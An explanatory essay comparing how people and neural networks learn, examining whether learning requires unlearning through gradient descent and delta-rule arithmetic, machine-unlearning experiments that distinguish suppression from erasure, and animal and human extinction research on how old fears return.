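# Human learning as a model for neural networks, and whether learning requires unlearning

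## How people and neural networks learn, and why they are compared

An artificial neural network is a computer program that acquires its abilities from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, image generators and translation software run on such networks. The mathematics is unfamiliar to most people, so engineers, journalists and judges commonly explain it by comparing the network to a human learner, saying that it "reads" text, "practises" and "remembers". Many also draw conclusions from the comparison, for instance about whether a network will forget old material when it takes in new, how much data it should need, or whether retraining can remove a dangerous ability.

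One such conclusion is that a network must unlearn old behavior before it can learn new behavior, just as teachers and managers sometimes say that a person must unlearn an old habit before a new one can replace it. But someone who learns Spanish does not lose her French as a result, which suggests that a network can learn without unlearning. These conclusions appear to conflict, though both rest on the same kind of analogy between people and machines. Judging between them takes some knowledge of how networks and people learn, and of what an argument from analogy can establish.

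### How a neural network learns

Neural networks are named after the brain's neurons. As a researcher on human reasoning explained in The Conversation in 2022, a network replaces neurons with simple nodes and represents the strength of the connection between two nodes by a single number, called a weight. Layers of nodes combine the input numbers according to these weights to produce an answer. Everything a network has learned from training is stored in its weights, and a large language model, a network that reads and writes text, has billions of them.

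Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce an error. The usual method is gradient descent, and a network with only one weight is enough to show it. Suppose this network multiplies its input by the weight w, and that for an input of 2 the right output is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2. It misses by 4, and the squared error is 16. The next step is to work out the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error E rises or falls as w increases. Here the slope is −16, so a larger w would help. Gradient descent then moves the weight a small way against the slope:

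new w = old w − (learning rate × slope of E)

With a learning rate of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. A real network adjusts all its weights this way at once, using backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find the slope for each weight.

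A language model's task is to predict the next word or, more precisely, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word. For example, the correct way to complete "The capital of Kazakhstan is" changed from "Astana" to "Nur-Sultan" in March 2019, when the country renamed its capital, and back to "Astana" in September 2022.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model works through a very broad body of text. Suppose the text stops in 2018. Whenever a passage continues with "Astana", the model's error depends on the probability it gave that word. A probability of 10 per cent yields an error of about 2.3 on the usual logarithmic scale, and 60 per cent yields about 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and after enough passages the model completes the sentence with "Astana". The model's output depends heavily on its training data. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms,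 Inc* (2025), a copyright ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the example of an image generator whose training data contained no bridge except the Golden Gate. If asked for a bridge, it would probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on narrower data. If developers fine-tune the model on news from 2020, the same arithmetic runs on the same weights, and the model will start to answer "Nur-Sultan". Developers also use fine-tuning to change how a model responds, for example to stop it from making offensive statements.

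In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers to a question such as "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" A person or a program scores the answers instead of supplying the right next word, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. If short, correct answers score highest, the model will learn to give the city's name and stop.

In-context learning does not change the weights. If a user pastes in a notice of the renaming and then asks for the capital, a capable model will answer "Nur-Sultan" because the notice is part of its current input. In a new conversation without the notice, the model from 2018 will answer "Astana" again.

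### How people learn

Neuroscientists broadly agree that people learn largely through changes at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Activity can strengthen or weaken a synapse, sometimes lastingly, and the brain also grows new synapses and loses old ones. A neural network's weights are a much simplified version of synapses. It is less clear how the brain determines which synapses should change after a mistake. According to the article in The Conversation, neuroscientists widely hold that the brain cannot run backpropagation because it lacks the necessary signals. Some researchers have proposed variants that a brain could use, but the article reports no evidence that any brain does, and the question remains open.

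The brain also has several memory systems. The best-known evidence is the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events. Yet he improved from day to day at tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. Learning skills and remembering events must therefore depend at least partly on different brain systems. People also have a short-lived working memory, which keeps a telephone number in mind for the few seconds it takes to dial it.

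People keep learning throughout their lives, although some things, such as the sounds of a foreign language, become harder to learn with age. Developers of language models, however, typically separate training from use. They train the weights, release the model, and leave the weights unchanged until the next version.

Someone who read a single newspaper report in 2019 that Astana had been renamed Nur-Sultan may, the next day, give the new name correctly, remember the old one, and recall reading the report on a train. Pretraining looks very different. According to The Conversation, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on 400 billion words. A person reading 150 words a minute without sleeping would need roughly 5,000 years to read that much.

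The article also says, less convincingly, that networks learn from examples with the desired output attached, whereas people mostly have to work out the right response for themselves. This is misleading for pretraining, because nobody labels the text and the "desired output" is just the next word. A child listening to adults could in principle use the same signal, by guessing how a sentence will continue and then hearing whether the guess was right.

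### Borrowing in both directions

Psychology gave AI some of its ideas. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) trace reinforcement learning to behaviourism, which explained learning by reward and punishment and treated the mind as a black box. They connect deep learning, which is learning in networks of many layers, with cognitivism, which from the late 1950s studied how the mind organises, stores and retrieves information. They mostly match the principles of each school with those of each technique, which is better evidence of similarity than of influence. For reinforcement learning, though, the vocabulary of reward leaves little doubt about the origin. They also make the more contentious claim that each technique inherited the weaknesses of its parent theory, but the borrowing happened whether or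 not they are right about this.

People now also describe human learning in terms of machine training. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered a question about AI's electricity use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he meant some twenty years of life and food. He then added the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. Evolution is a different process from growing up, and training a neural network might resemble it instead.

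The best-known statement of the comparison came from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said at London Tech Week in June 2025 that "the way you program an AI is like the way you program a person." Iddo Gefen, a doctoral candidate in cognitive neuroscience at Columbia University, objected the following month in the Los Angeles Times, writing that "we don't train, fine-tune or optimize in the way that AI does." He had noticed such words entering descriptions of human behaviour at conferences and in courses, and he compared them to older metaphors that likened the brain to a clock, a switchboard and a computer.

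Huang and Gefen contradict each other less than it seems, because Huang was talking about instructing a finished model and Gefen about training one. In the context given by Dataconomy (2025), Huang meant that anyone can now get a poem or a program out of a computer by asking nicely in ordinary language. Such requests don't change the model's weights, whereas training does. It is quite possible that instructing a model resembles instructing a person but training a model does not resemble raising one. Gefen's contrast between human and AI memory is similarly loose. He observes that human memory evolved to forget and reshape, while AI memory can store information with much less distortion. But his example is the ChatGPT feature that retains personal details across conversations, which doesn't show how faithfully a network's weights preserve what the network has learned.

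In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) names the belief that human thought works like a large language model and calls it a bias. He argues that people see models produce human-like language and infer that humans must think as models do, although similar output does not entail a similar mechanism. He accepts some comparisons, since people also predict, generalise, imitate and recombine. He also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is. Gefen's report from conferences is one person's impression.

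Psychology and AI borrow ideas from each other, so comparisons between them call for some caution. If psychologists describe memory in terms taken from AI, and engineers then note how well their systems fit that description, the fit comes partly from the shared vocabulary and is weak evidence about brains or networks.

### What an argument from analogy can establish

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The comparison between people and neural networks therefore depends on shared relations, such as the relation between a mistake and the change that follows it. The fact that neurons are living cells and weights are numbers in a computer does not by itself count against the comparison.

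The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as one that starts from known similarities between a source and a target, and concludes that some further property of the source, or a similar one, also belongs to the target. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it ranges from strong to negligible.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that one lay such arguments out in a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Three terms go with the method, which the encyclopedia traces to an earlier discussion by John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy covers what people accept about the source but have not yet settled for the target, and the property to be carried over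 comes from there. With people as the source and language models as the target, a short version looks like this:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Experience changes the strength of synapses | Training changes the weights |
| | Practice helps with new cases similar to the old ones | Training helps with new inputs similar to the old ones |
| Negative analogy | Several memory systems, partly in separate brain structures | One set of weights for everything learned in training |
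| | Learning continues throughout life | Weights usually stay fixed after release |
| Neutral analogy | Someone who has learned "Nur-Sultan" can often still recall "Astana" | Does a model fine-tuned on "Nur-Sultan" still hold "Astana"? |

Hesse also drew attention to the relations within each column, that is, whether the known features of the source have anything to do with the property in question. These relations can matter more than the number of matching rows, as two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed several similarities between the earth and the other planets, such as orbiting the sun and turning on an axis, and thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they too bore life. He had little reason to think that those features were enough to produce life. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound, meperidine, made the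 tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Schaumann had fewer similarities to go on than Reid, but his concerned how the drugs acted on the body, which pain relief also depends on.

Two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered the comparison between people and models in the same week of June 2025, and their disagreement shows that its force depends on which property is carried over from one to the other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the writers suing the AI company Anthropic argued that training a model on their books was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup used the same comparison to reject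 their argument. He reasoned that nobody may charge a reader each time she recalls a book or draws on it in her own writing, and that Anthropic's models had trained on the books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer". He also dismissed the worry about competing works, which he likened to the result of teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the point about schoolchildren an "inapt analogy", because a single person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. (He nevertheless ruled for Meta, since the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence of such harm.) His objection is about scale, not about whether training resembles reading. That difference in scale matters a great deal for damage to a market but might not matter at all for some other conclusion.

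The claim that learning requires unlearning needs the same treatment, but it is far from obvious that people unlearn the old when they learn the new. An argument from analogy has to start from a property that the source is known to have. The newspaper reader now says "Nur-Sultan", but she still remembers "Astana". Whether she has unlearned anything depends on whether the word means that she no longer gives the old answer or that she has lost the knowledge behind it. If people do unlearn in one of these senses, the argument must still show that they do so because of something they share with networks. Unlearning is a good test of which conclusions about neural networks can be drawn from how people learn, because experimenters can look for it separately in people, animals and networks, and compare what they find.

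## What "unlearning" can mean, and what a weight update does to old knowledge

People use "unlearning" to mean at least five things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. A driver who moves to France after ten years of driving in Britain is a harder test than a city that changes its name, because she must act within a second and cannot give both the old response and the new one.

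### Five senses of the word

Displacement occurs when a learner gives a new response to an input in place of an old one. A driver used to keeping left must keep right in France, and she cannot do both at once. If she drives there safely, the new response has displaced the old one. An observer cannot tell from her driving there whether she has lost the old habit or is only holding it in check.

Suppression means the learner still has the old knowledge but does not express it. Suppose the driver returns to Dover after five years. If she drives well on the left within minutes, while a French driver of similar experience needs days, she must have kept something from her British years.

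Erasure means the old knowledge is gone, so no test can tell the learner from one that never had it. This is a demanding standard. If she needed as long in Dover as the French driver, that would be good evidence of erasure, but another test might still tell them apart, such as which way each first glances at a roundabout.

Interference is unintended harm that learning one thing does to the storage or recall of another. If the driver drifts to the right on an empty lane in Kent, her practice in France has interfered with her British driving. This is interference because she still needs the old response in Kent, whereas in France the same movement would be what she had practised.

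Deliberate removal is an attempt to get rid of chosen knowledge. An instructor might drill the driver until she never starts to the left again. Engineers call this machine unlearning when they do it to neural networks. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describes its aim as making a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. The name describes what engineers intend, which may differ from what they achieve. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

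These senses can overlap in a single event because they describe different aspects of it. Displacement concerns behaviour, while suppression and erasure concern what remains stored. Whether a loss counts as interference or deliberate removal depends partly on whether anyone wanted it. The driver in Kent may show displacement, suppression and interference at once.

It is also unclear what counts as one piece of knowledge. Driving on the left involves choosing a side, looking in the correct direction at junctions, and placing the car within its lane. Dutch drivers, who drive on the right, keep slightly to the right of the lane's centre. *Right-lateralised lane keeping in young and older British drivers* suggests that they probably learned this habit, either to stay clear of oncoming traffic or because they sit on the left of the car. The study did not follow anyone who changed sides. Still,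 a driver could plausibly replace one of these habits and keep another, and then there would be no single answer to whether she had unlearned British driving.

Research on human memory has similar distinctions. Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller (2024) report in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* that philosophers separate permanent loss from temporary inaccessibility, and that psychologists separate how strongly a person has stored something from how easily they can retrieve it. The meaning of "forgetting" also shifts within the survey. They write that forgetting "does not naturally occur in machines", but soon afterwards describe models that lose old information when they learn new information. Both statements can be true only if "forgetting" has a narrower meaning in the first, presumably the useful kind that clears away what a learner no longer needs.

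### Telling suppression from erasure

Suppression and erasure can produce the same behaviour, so researchers often distinguish them by how quickly the learner relearns. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to mice that had learned to expect sugar water after a tone. Two procedures stopped the mice from responding to the tone. After one, the mice relearned the link within a few trials, but after the other, they took about as long as they had the first time. The paper concludes that only the second procedure erased the memory.

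To check whether such tests work on networks, Kaleem built models whose contents he knew in advance. He invented 156 people, gave each a birth city, and taught most of these facts to two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. He then tried to make the models forget 48 of the people. For comparison, he trained other copies that never saw those 48. In another set, he froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the 48 people's birth cities, so whatever the frozen layers encoded about those people remained even when the models no longer gave the answers.

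Questions about the birth cities did not distinguish the models that hid the facts from those that had never learned them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, ordinary questions scored 0.52 to 0.55 and reworded ones 0.51 to 0.58. Kaleem then retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much it improved on the other half. This test scored 0.65 to 0.80, so it detected the hidden facts, though far from perfectly. The models were tiny by current standards and each fact was a single word, so the setting was simpler than any real case, but the negative result about questions does not depend much on scale. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) likewise object that the usual evaluations of machine unlearning look only at a model's output.

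Passing one test does not establish erasure either. Kaleem tested models that had undergone standard unlearning methods. A simple classifier could read the facts from their internal activity no better than from that of a never-taught model, but they relearned the facts faster than a never-taught model did. Erasure therefore has to be defined as passing every test, though in practice a researcher can only report which tests found no trace of the facts.

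### Two arguments, premise by premise

With these senses in hand, it is possible to state the two conflicting claims about networks as arguments. One starts from how a network stores what it knows:

1. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights.
2. Learning something new changes those weights.
3. Therefore, learning something new must erase the old.

The other starts from people:

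1. People learn new things without erasing old ones.
2. Networks learn as people do.
3. Therefore, networks need not erase old things either.

The argument from shared weights concludes that knowledge disappears because the weights change. This follows only if any change to the weights that hold a piece of knowledge destroys that knowledge. But a change in the weights does not always change what the network does. For example, if a network with two weights outputs their sum when its input is (1, 1), training that raises one weight by 3 and lowers the other by 3 leaves that output unchanged.

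Experiments that trace a fact to particular weights help test whether storage is shared, and the arithmetic of training helps test whether new learning changes the weights. A drop in a network's performance on old material is only weak evidence for the missing premise, because the old knowledge may be suppressed rather than erased. Relearning and other recovery tests give more direct evidence. Because the conclusion is that learning must cause unlearning, a single network that learned something new and lost nothing would refute it. It can't be proved by finding networks that did lose something, however many there are.

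The woman who learns Spanish and keeps her French supports the first premise of the argument from human learning, but the premise may not hold in every case. One possible exception is extinction, in which a learned response declines when the outcome that reinforced it stops coming. Researchers who study people and animals still debate whether extinction undoes the old learning or adds new learning that suppresses it. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* sets out the dispute, and *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* allows that both may happen.

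The premise that networks learn as people do calls for experiments that give both the same material. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as the wings, settled six of the eight kinds of bug, and the other two kinds were exceptions. For each person, the researchers also trained a small network on that person's exact sequence of 240 trials. They varied only the order in which the exceptions appeared, and then counted how many learners followed the rule together with its exceptions at the final test:

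| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions rare at first, then more frequent | 65% | 51% |
| Exceptions mixed in evenly | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions frequent at first, then withdrawn | 19% | 29% |

The order affected people and networks in the same direction, which gives the premise some support. But the similarity is partly built in, because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match the people's average accuracy. The "unlearning" is also mild, since a successful learner replaces the simple rule with new answers for two kinds of bug and keeps applying it to the other six. People who met the exceptions early did badly on them later, which the researchers call consistent with overwriting. This result is equally consistent with suppression, because the study measured accuracy and not how fast people could relearn the exceptions.

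*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) notes that animals quickly resume an extinguished behaviour when the reward returns, and lists this among several properties that are hard to reconcile with how networks train and behave. But Kaleem's models also relearned hidden facts faster than models that had never known them, so animals and networks may differ only in degree here.

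### One update in a linear memory

The missing premise in the argument from shared weights is partly a question of arithmetic, and a memory with one layer of weights is simple enough to answer it by hand. Its input is a list of numbers, and it has one weight for each. To get the output, multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. Training follows the delta rule:

new weights = old weights + step size × (target − output) × input

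Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the rule in 1960. It is gradient descent on the squared error, as Irie and Gershman (2025) show in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. The one-weight network that learned to turn 2 into 6 followed this rule. Several recent language models use it to update a small memory as they process text, so researchers have lately worked out the rule's behaviour in some detail.

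If the step size is 1, the rule splits into three parts, a decomposition that *δ-mem* (2026) spells out for a more elaborate version:

new weights = old weights − (old output × input) + (target × input)

The first part keeps the existing weights, the second removes the old output for this input, and the third writes the new one, so the delta rule literally unlearns as it learns. A rule that only adds leaves the old output in place and gives poor answers. If it stores an output of 1 for some input and then −1 for the same input, the output becomes 0. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) simulated 1,000 trials in which each rule was given an old value and then a new one for the same input. The delta rule's output matched the new value almost perfectly, while the additive rule's output was no closer to the new value than to the old one. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) describes a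 variant that sets the strengths of the removal and the writing separately.

The argument from shared weights is about how an update for one input affects everything else the network knows. That effect depends on how much the inputs overlap. Take two inputs, A and B, each of length 1, meaning that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Their overlap c is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is 0 if A and B are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Let an output of 1 mean "keep left" and −1 mean "keep right".

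The memory starts with all its weights at zero and learns to give 1 for A. One full step sets the weights equal to A itself. The output for A is then 1, and the output for B is already c, before any training on B, simply because B resembles A. Next the memory learns to give −1 for B. The error is −1 − c, so a full step changes the weights to

A − (1 + c)B

The output for B is now c − (1 + c) = −1, as required. The output for A has moved as well, although nobody trained on A again:

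1 − c(1 + c) = 1 − c − c²

At c = 0, learning B leaves the output for A at 1. At c = 0.5, the output for A falls to 0.25, which is close to zero but still means "left". It crosses zero at an overlap of about 0.62, beyond which the answer for A is wrong, and reaches −1 at c = 1.

A memory can give a wrong answer for A and still retain knowledge of it. Erasure is defined by comparison with a memory that never learned A. That memory would learn B from zero weights, end up with weights of −B, and output −c for A. The difference between the two memories' outputs for A is (1 − c − c²) − (−c) = 1 − c².

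| Overlap c | A's output if the memory learned A, then B | A's output if it learned only B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | −0.31 | −0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the row for 0.75, the memory retains some knowledge of A, although someone looking only at its answer, which is now "right", would conclude that it had forgotten A. Its output for A is nearer the correct one than that of a memory that never learned A, so it has less to relearn. The two memories are identical in every weight only at c = 1, where the old knowledge is erased.

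This is because an update moves the weights only in the direction of the current input. The part of A at right angles to B stays as it was, and at c = 1, A has no such part. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) states more generally that, under the delta rule, interference with other stored items depends only on the overlap between inputs. The paper proposes a different rule that also protects items if their stored outputs are at right angles.

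Training usually takes many small steps, so the old answer fades gradually even when the inputs overlap completely. Suppose we train the memory on the same input r times with the old output, then r times with the new one, and let q be the share of an error that remains after r steps. According to *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, the final output is (1 − q) × (q × old + new). With a step size of 0.1 and ten repetitions of each, q is about 0.35, and the output is about 0.23 times the old value plus 0.65 times the new. After fifty repetitions of each, about half a per cent of the old value is left.

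### Order, room and context

At c = 0.5 the memory lost most of its output for A, although it could have stored both answers. The weights 2A − 2B give 2 − 1 = 1 for A and 1 − 2 = −1 for B. The loss came from the order of training. When the memory learned B, the error did not include its output for A, so nothing directed the update toward weights that suit both.

Training the memory on A again and then on B again raises its output for A from 0.25 to 0.81, and another round raises it to 0.95. Each round leaves a quarter of the previous shortfall. In general, the fraction left is c², where c is the overlap, so with an overlap of 0.9 each round leaves 81 per cent and the output for A recovers much more slowly.

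Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved more general results about linear models that learn tasks perfectly, one after another. When each task has a single input of length 1, this procedure is the delta rule with a full step. After a single pass through two tasks, they found no forgetting when the inputs were at right angles or overlapped completely, and the most forgetting in between. When the two tasks kept alternating, the model converged on weights that fit both, most slowly when the tasks were nearly identical. They also constructed long sequences of tasks, each seen once, that made the model lose almost everything it had learned earlier, even though one set of weights would have fit every task.

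Evron and colleagues' result for complete overlap differs from the table above, where complete overlap was the worst case, because they consider only tasks that a single set of weights of limited size can satisfy together. Nearly identical inputs must then have nearly identical outputs. The example instead requires opposite outputs however similar the inputs become. The weights that satisfy both are (A − B) ÷ (1 − c), where c is the overlap, so A − B is multiplied by 2 at an overlap of 0.5, by 10 at 0.9 and by 100 at 0.99. At c = 1 no weights satisfy both, because one input cannot have two outputs.

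A memory can also run out of room. With two weights and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), outputs of 1 and −1 fix both weights completely. A third input, (0.6, 0.8), must then give 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. To make it give 1, at least one of the first two outputs has to change, regardless of the order of training or how often it repeats. More practice on old material would therefore not fix this loss, though it would fix one caused by training order. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes the same limit in memories inside language models, where new associations overwrite old ones once the memory exceeds its capacity. Its remedy is a second store that keeps exact copies of selected items.

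The conflict at c = 1 can be resolved by changing the input instead. The British and French roads give the memory identical inputs only because the input doesn't include the country. Suppose the input has three numbers, one for the view of the road, one that is on in Britain and one that is on in France. Scaled to length 1, the British input A is (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2 and the French input B is (1, 0, 1) ÷ √2. Their overlap is 0.5, and the weights 2A − 2B now solve the problem. These weights are zero for the view of the road and opposite for the two countries, so the memory's output is left in Britain and right in France.

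Having a solution available does not mean that training will find it. If the memory learns Britain first and then France, with no return visits, it ends up with an output of 0.25 for Britain. It would still keep left there, though with little margin. A memory that had learned only France would have an output of −0.5 and keep right. The returning driver in Dover is in a similar position if she is slower than she used to be and still quicker than her French neighbour. (The example shows only that such a pattern is possible in a memory of this kind, and is no evidence about how people store habits.)

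The same remedy works for the renamed capital. "The capital of Kazakhstan is" can have only one best completion, but "In 2018 the capital of Kazakhstan was" and "In 2020 the capital of Kazakhstan was" are different inputs, so their best completions can differ.

The missing premise is therefore false for this simple memory. Training can change shared weights without harming an old answer. Even when it does spoil an old answer, the information behind that answer may remain. In a large network with many layers, the effect on old answers depends on how much the internal patterns produced by two inputs overlap, and training itself changes that overlap. Evron and colleagues note that linear results carry over to deep networks in one special case, roughly when the networks are so wide that training hardly changes these internal patterns. How much a real language model loses, including the sharp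 losses known as catastrophic forgetting, has to be measured by experiment.

### Why an old answer becomes less probable

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

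Suppose that a model considers only three answers to the question about Kazakhstan's capital, and that each is a single token. It gives "Astana" a probability of 0.90 and gives "Nur-Sultan" and "Almaty" 0.05 each. Training now treats "Nur-Sultan" as correct. With the usual logarithmic error, the slope for each score is the answer's probability, minus one if the answer is correct. A step of size 1 against the slope, taken directly on the scores, has this effect:

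| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.67 |
| Nur-Sultan | 0.05 | +0.95 | 0.24 |
| Almaty | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

"Almaty" has become more probable even though its score fell, because the score of "Astana" fell much further. A change in an answer's probability is therefore a poor guide to how that answer's own score changed.

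Now suppose the step had raised the score of "Nur-Sultan" by 0.95 and left the other two scores alone. The probabilities would have been about 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05. "Astana" would have become less probable even though its own score hadn't changed. Because probabilities add up to one, "Astana" cannot stay at 0.90 once "Nur-Sultan" rises above 0.10. This is displacement, and it doesn't show whether the model still stores what originally made it say "Astana".

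A model can still store a fact when it gives the correct answer an extremely low probability, as Kaleem's models illustrate. A version of GPT-2 that had never learned a person's birth city gave the correct city a probability of roughly 1 in 8,000 on average (a logarithm of −9.0). The versions that hid the city gave it far lower probabilities, with average logarithms of −46 and −28, although their frozen layers still encoded it. Some of the drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people whom no model had learned about. But a model that never learned about a person has no basis for ranking the true city below all the others, so an abnormally low probability for that city is a sign of what the model once learned.

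### New behaviour with no change to the weights

In-context learning replaces an old answer without any training. The model from 2018 answers "Nur-Sultan" after reading the notice of the renaming with its weights unchanged, so it doesn't need to unlearn anything to give the new answer.

Irie and Gershman explain that the change is instead in how much weight the model gives each part of its input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each new token adds an entry to a temporary memory, and earlier entries stay unchanged until they fall outside the length of text the model can handle. To produce its next output, the model weights these entries by relevance, again using a softmax. The relevance scores add up to one, so one entry can gain weight only if others lose it. The notice can thus dominate the answer while everything else in the input remains available.

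By contrast, models that use the delta rule for their temporary memory have a fixed amount of it, and a new entry can overwrite an old one within the same conversation, by the arithmetic set out above. Irie and Gershman call the contents of this memory "fast weights" because they change with every token, and distinguish them from the slow weights, which change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Even in these models, then, new entries can overwrite earlier parts of a conversation without changing what the model learned in training.

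The second premise of the argument from shared weights is that learning something new changes the weights. This is true of training but not of in-context learning, where a model can give a new answer while its weights stay the same. A defender of the argument could reply that using a notice is not really learning, because the new answer lasts only as long as the notice stays in the input. The argument would then apply only to lasting changes, and so to pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

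## Whether people and animals unlearn

The argument from human learning depends on the premise that people learn new things without erasing old ones. The woman who learns Spanish and keeps her French is an easy case, because nothing in Spanish contradicts her French. It is harder to tell whether the premise holds when experience contradicts what a learner knows and she stops acting on it. Psychologists have studied such cases since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs a century ago, mostly through extinction.

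### How an extinguished response comes back

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a mild electric shock. After a few pairings, it freezes whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, and the freezing fades. Someone who watched only the last session could reasonably say that the rat had unlearned its fear.

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews four ways in which the fear can return:

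| Effect | What happens after extinction |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes, and the rat freezes at the tone again |
| Renewal | The rat hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place, and freezes |
| Reinstatement | The rat receives a few shocks without the tone, and later freezes at the tone |
| Rapid reacquisition | The experimenter pairs tone and shock again, and the rat relearns faster than one that never had the training |

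Spontaneous recovery and renewal are the most informative, because the rat receives no further shocks before the test, so whatever makes it freeze must have survived extinction. Spontaneous recovery can also be complete. Rats received seven pairings of tone and shock, and then 20 tones alone an hour later. The longer the experimenters waited before testing them, the more the rats froze at the tone, and after ten days their fear had fully returned.

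Renewal also occurs in people. Bouton describes an experiment by Mystkowski and colleagues on students who were afraid of spiders. Each had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on an outdoor patio, which reduced their distress. A week later they met the spider again in both places, in an order that varied between students. About 7.5 per cent of the lost distress had returned in the familiar place, and about 30 per cent in the new one. In a similar experiment by Collins and Brandon, social drinkers saw and smelled beer in a distinctive room seven to ten times, until it made them salivate less and want a drink less. When they moved to a different room, between 69 and 92 per cent of the lost response returned.

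More extinction training does not reliably prevent a learned response from returning. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats had eight pairings of a signal with shock in one box, then 84 presentations of the signal alone in another. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of the 84, but the fear came back when they returned to the first box. Other researchers found as much of this effect, called renewal, after 100 extinction trials as after 20.

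The same effects matter to therapists, because exposure therapy for phobias works by extinction. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) reports that between 19 and 62 per cent of patients who benefit from the therapy later relapse. Even the lower figure would be surprising if therapy normally erased the fear.

### A second meaning for the same signal

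Bouton concludes that extinction leaves the old learning in place and adds something new. Before extinction, the tone meant that a shock was coming. Afterward it also means that no shock is coming, and the rat relies on context to settle which meaning applies. He compares the tone to an ambiguous word, such as "Fire!", which calls for one reaction in a cinema and another at a shooting range. Besides the room, the context can include a drug the animal has taken, its mood, recent events, or the time that has passed. On this view, spontaneous recovery is a kind of renewal caused by a change of time instead of place.

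If fear returns because the animal fails to recall extinction, a reminder of extinction should reduce that return. Experimenters tested this by presenting a brief cue during extinction and again just before the final test. The cue weakened both spontaneous recovery and renewal. In the beer study, a distinctive pencil and clipboard that the drinkers had used during extinction had the same effect. These results would be unexpected if extinction simply erased the original learning.

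Rats that learn to fear a tone in one box usually fear it just as much in another, but extinction carries over poorly. Bouton reports that other kinds of safety learning transfer well between places, which suggests that learning "no shock" is not fragile in general. Extinction seems to transfer poorly because it comes second. The animal treats its first lesson about the tone as the rule and its second as an exception that holds in particular circumstances.

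Old learning can also survive when an outcome is replaced rather than stopped. In counterconditioning, a tone that used to precede shock comes to precede food. The rat's fear declines and it begins to behave as if food were coming. The new response displaces the old one without erasing it. When Bouton's group tested rats 28 days later, the fear had returned, and going back to the box where the shocks took place also revived it.

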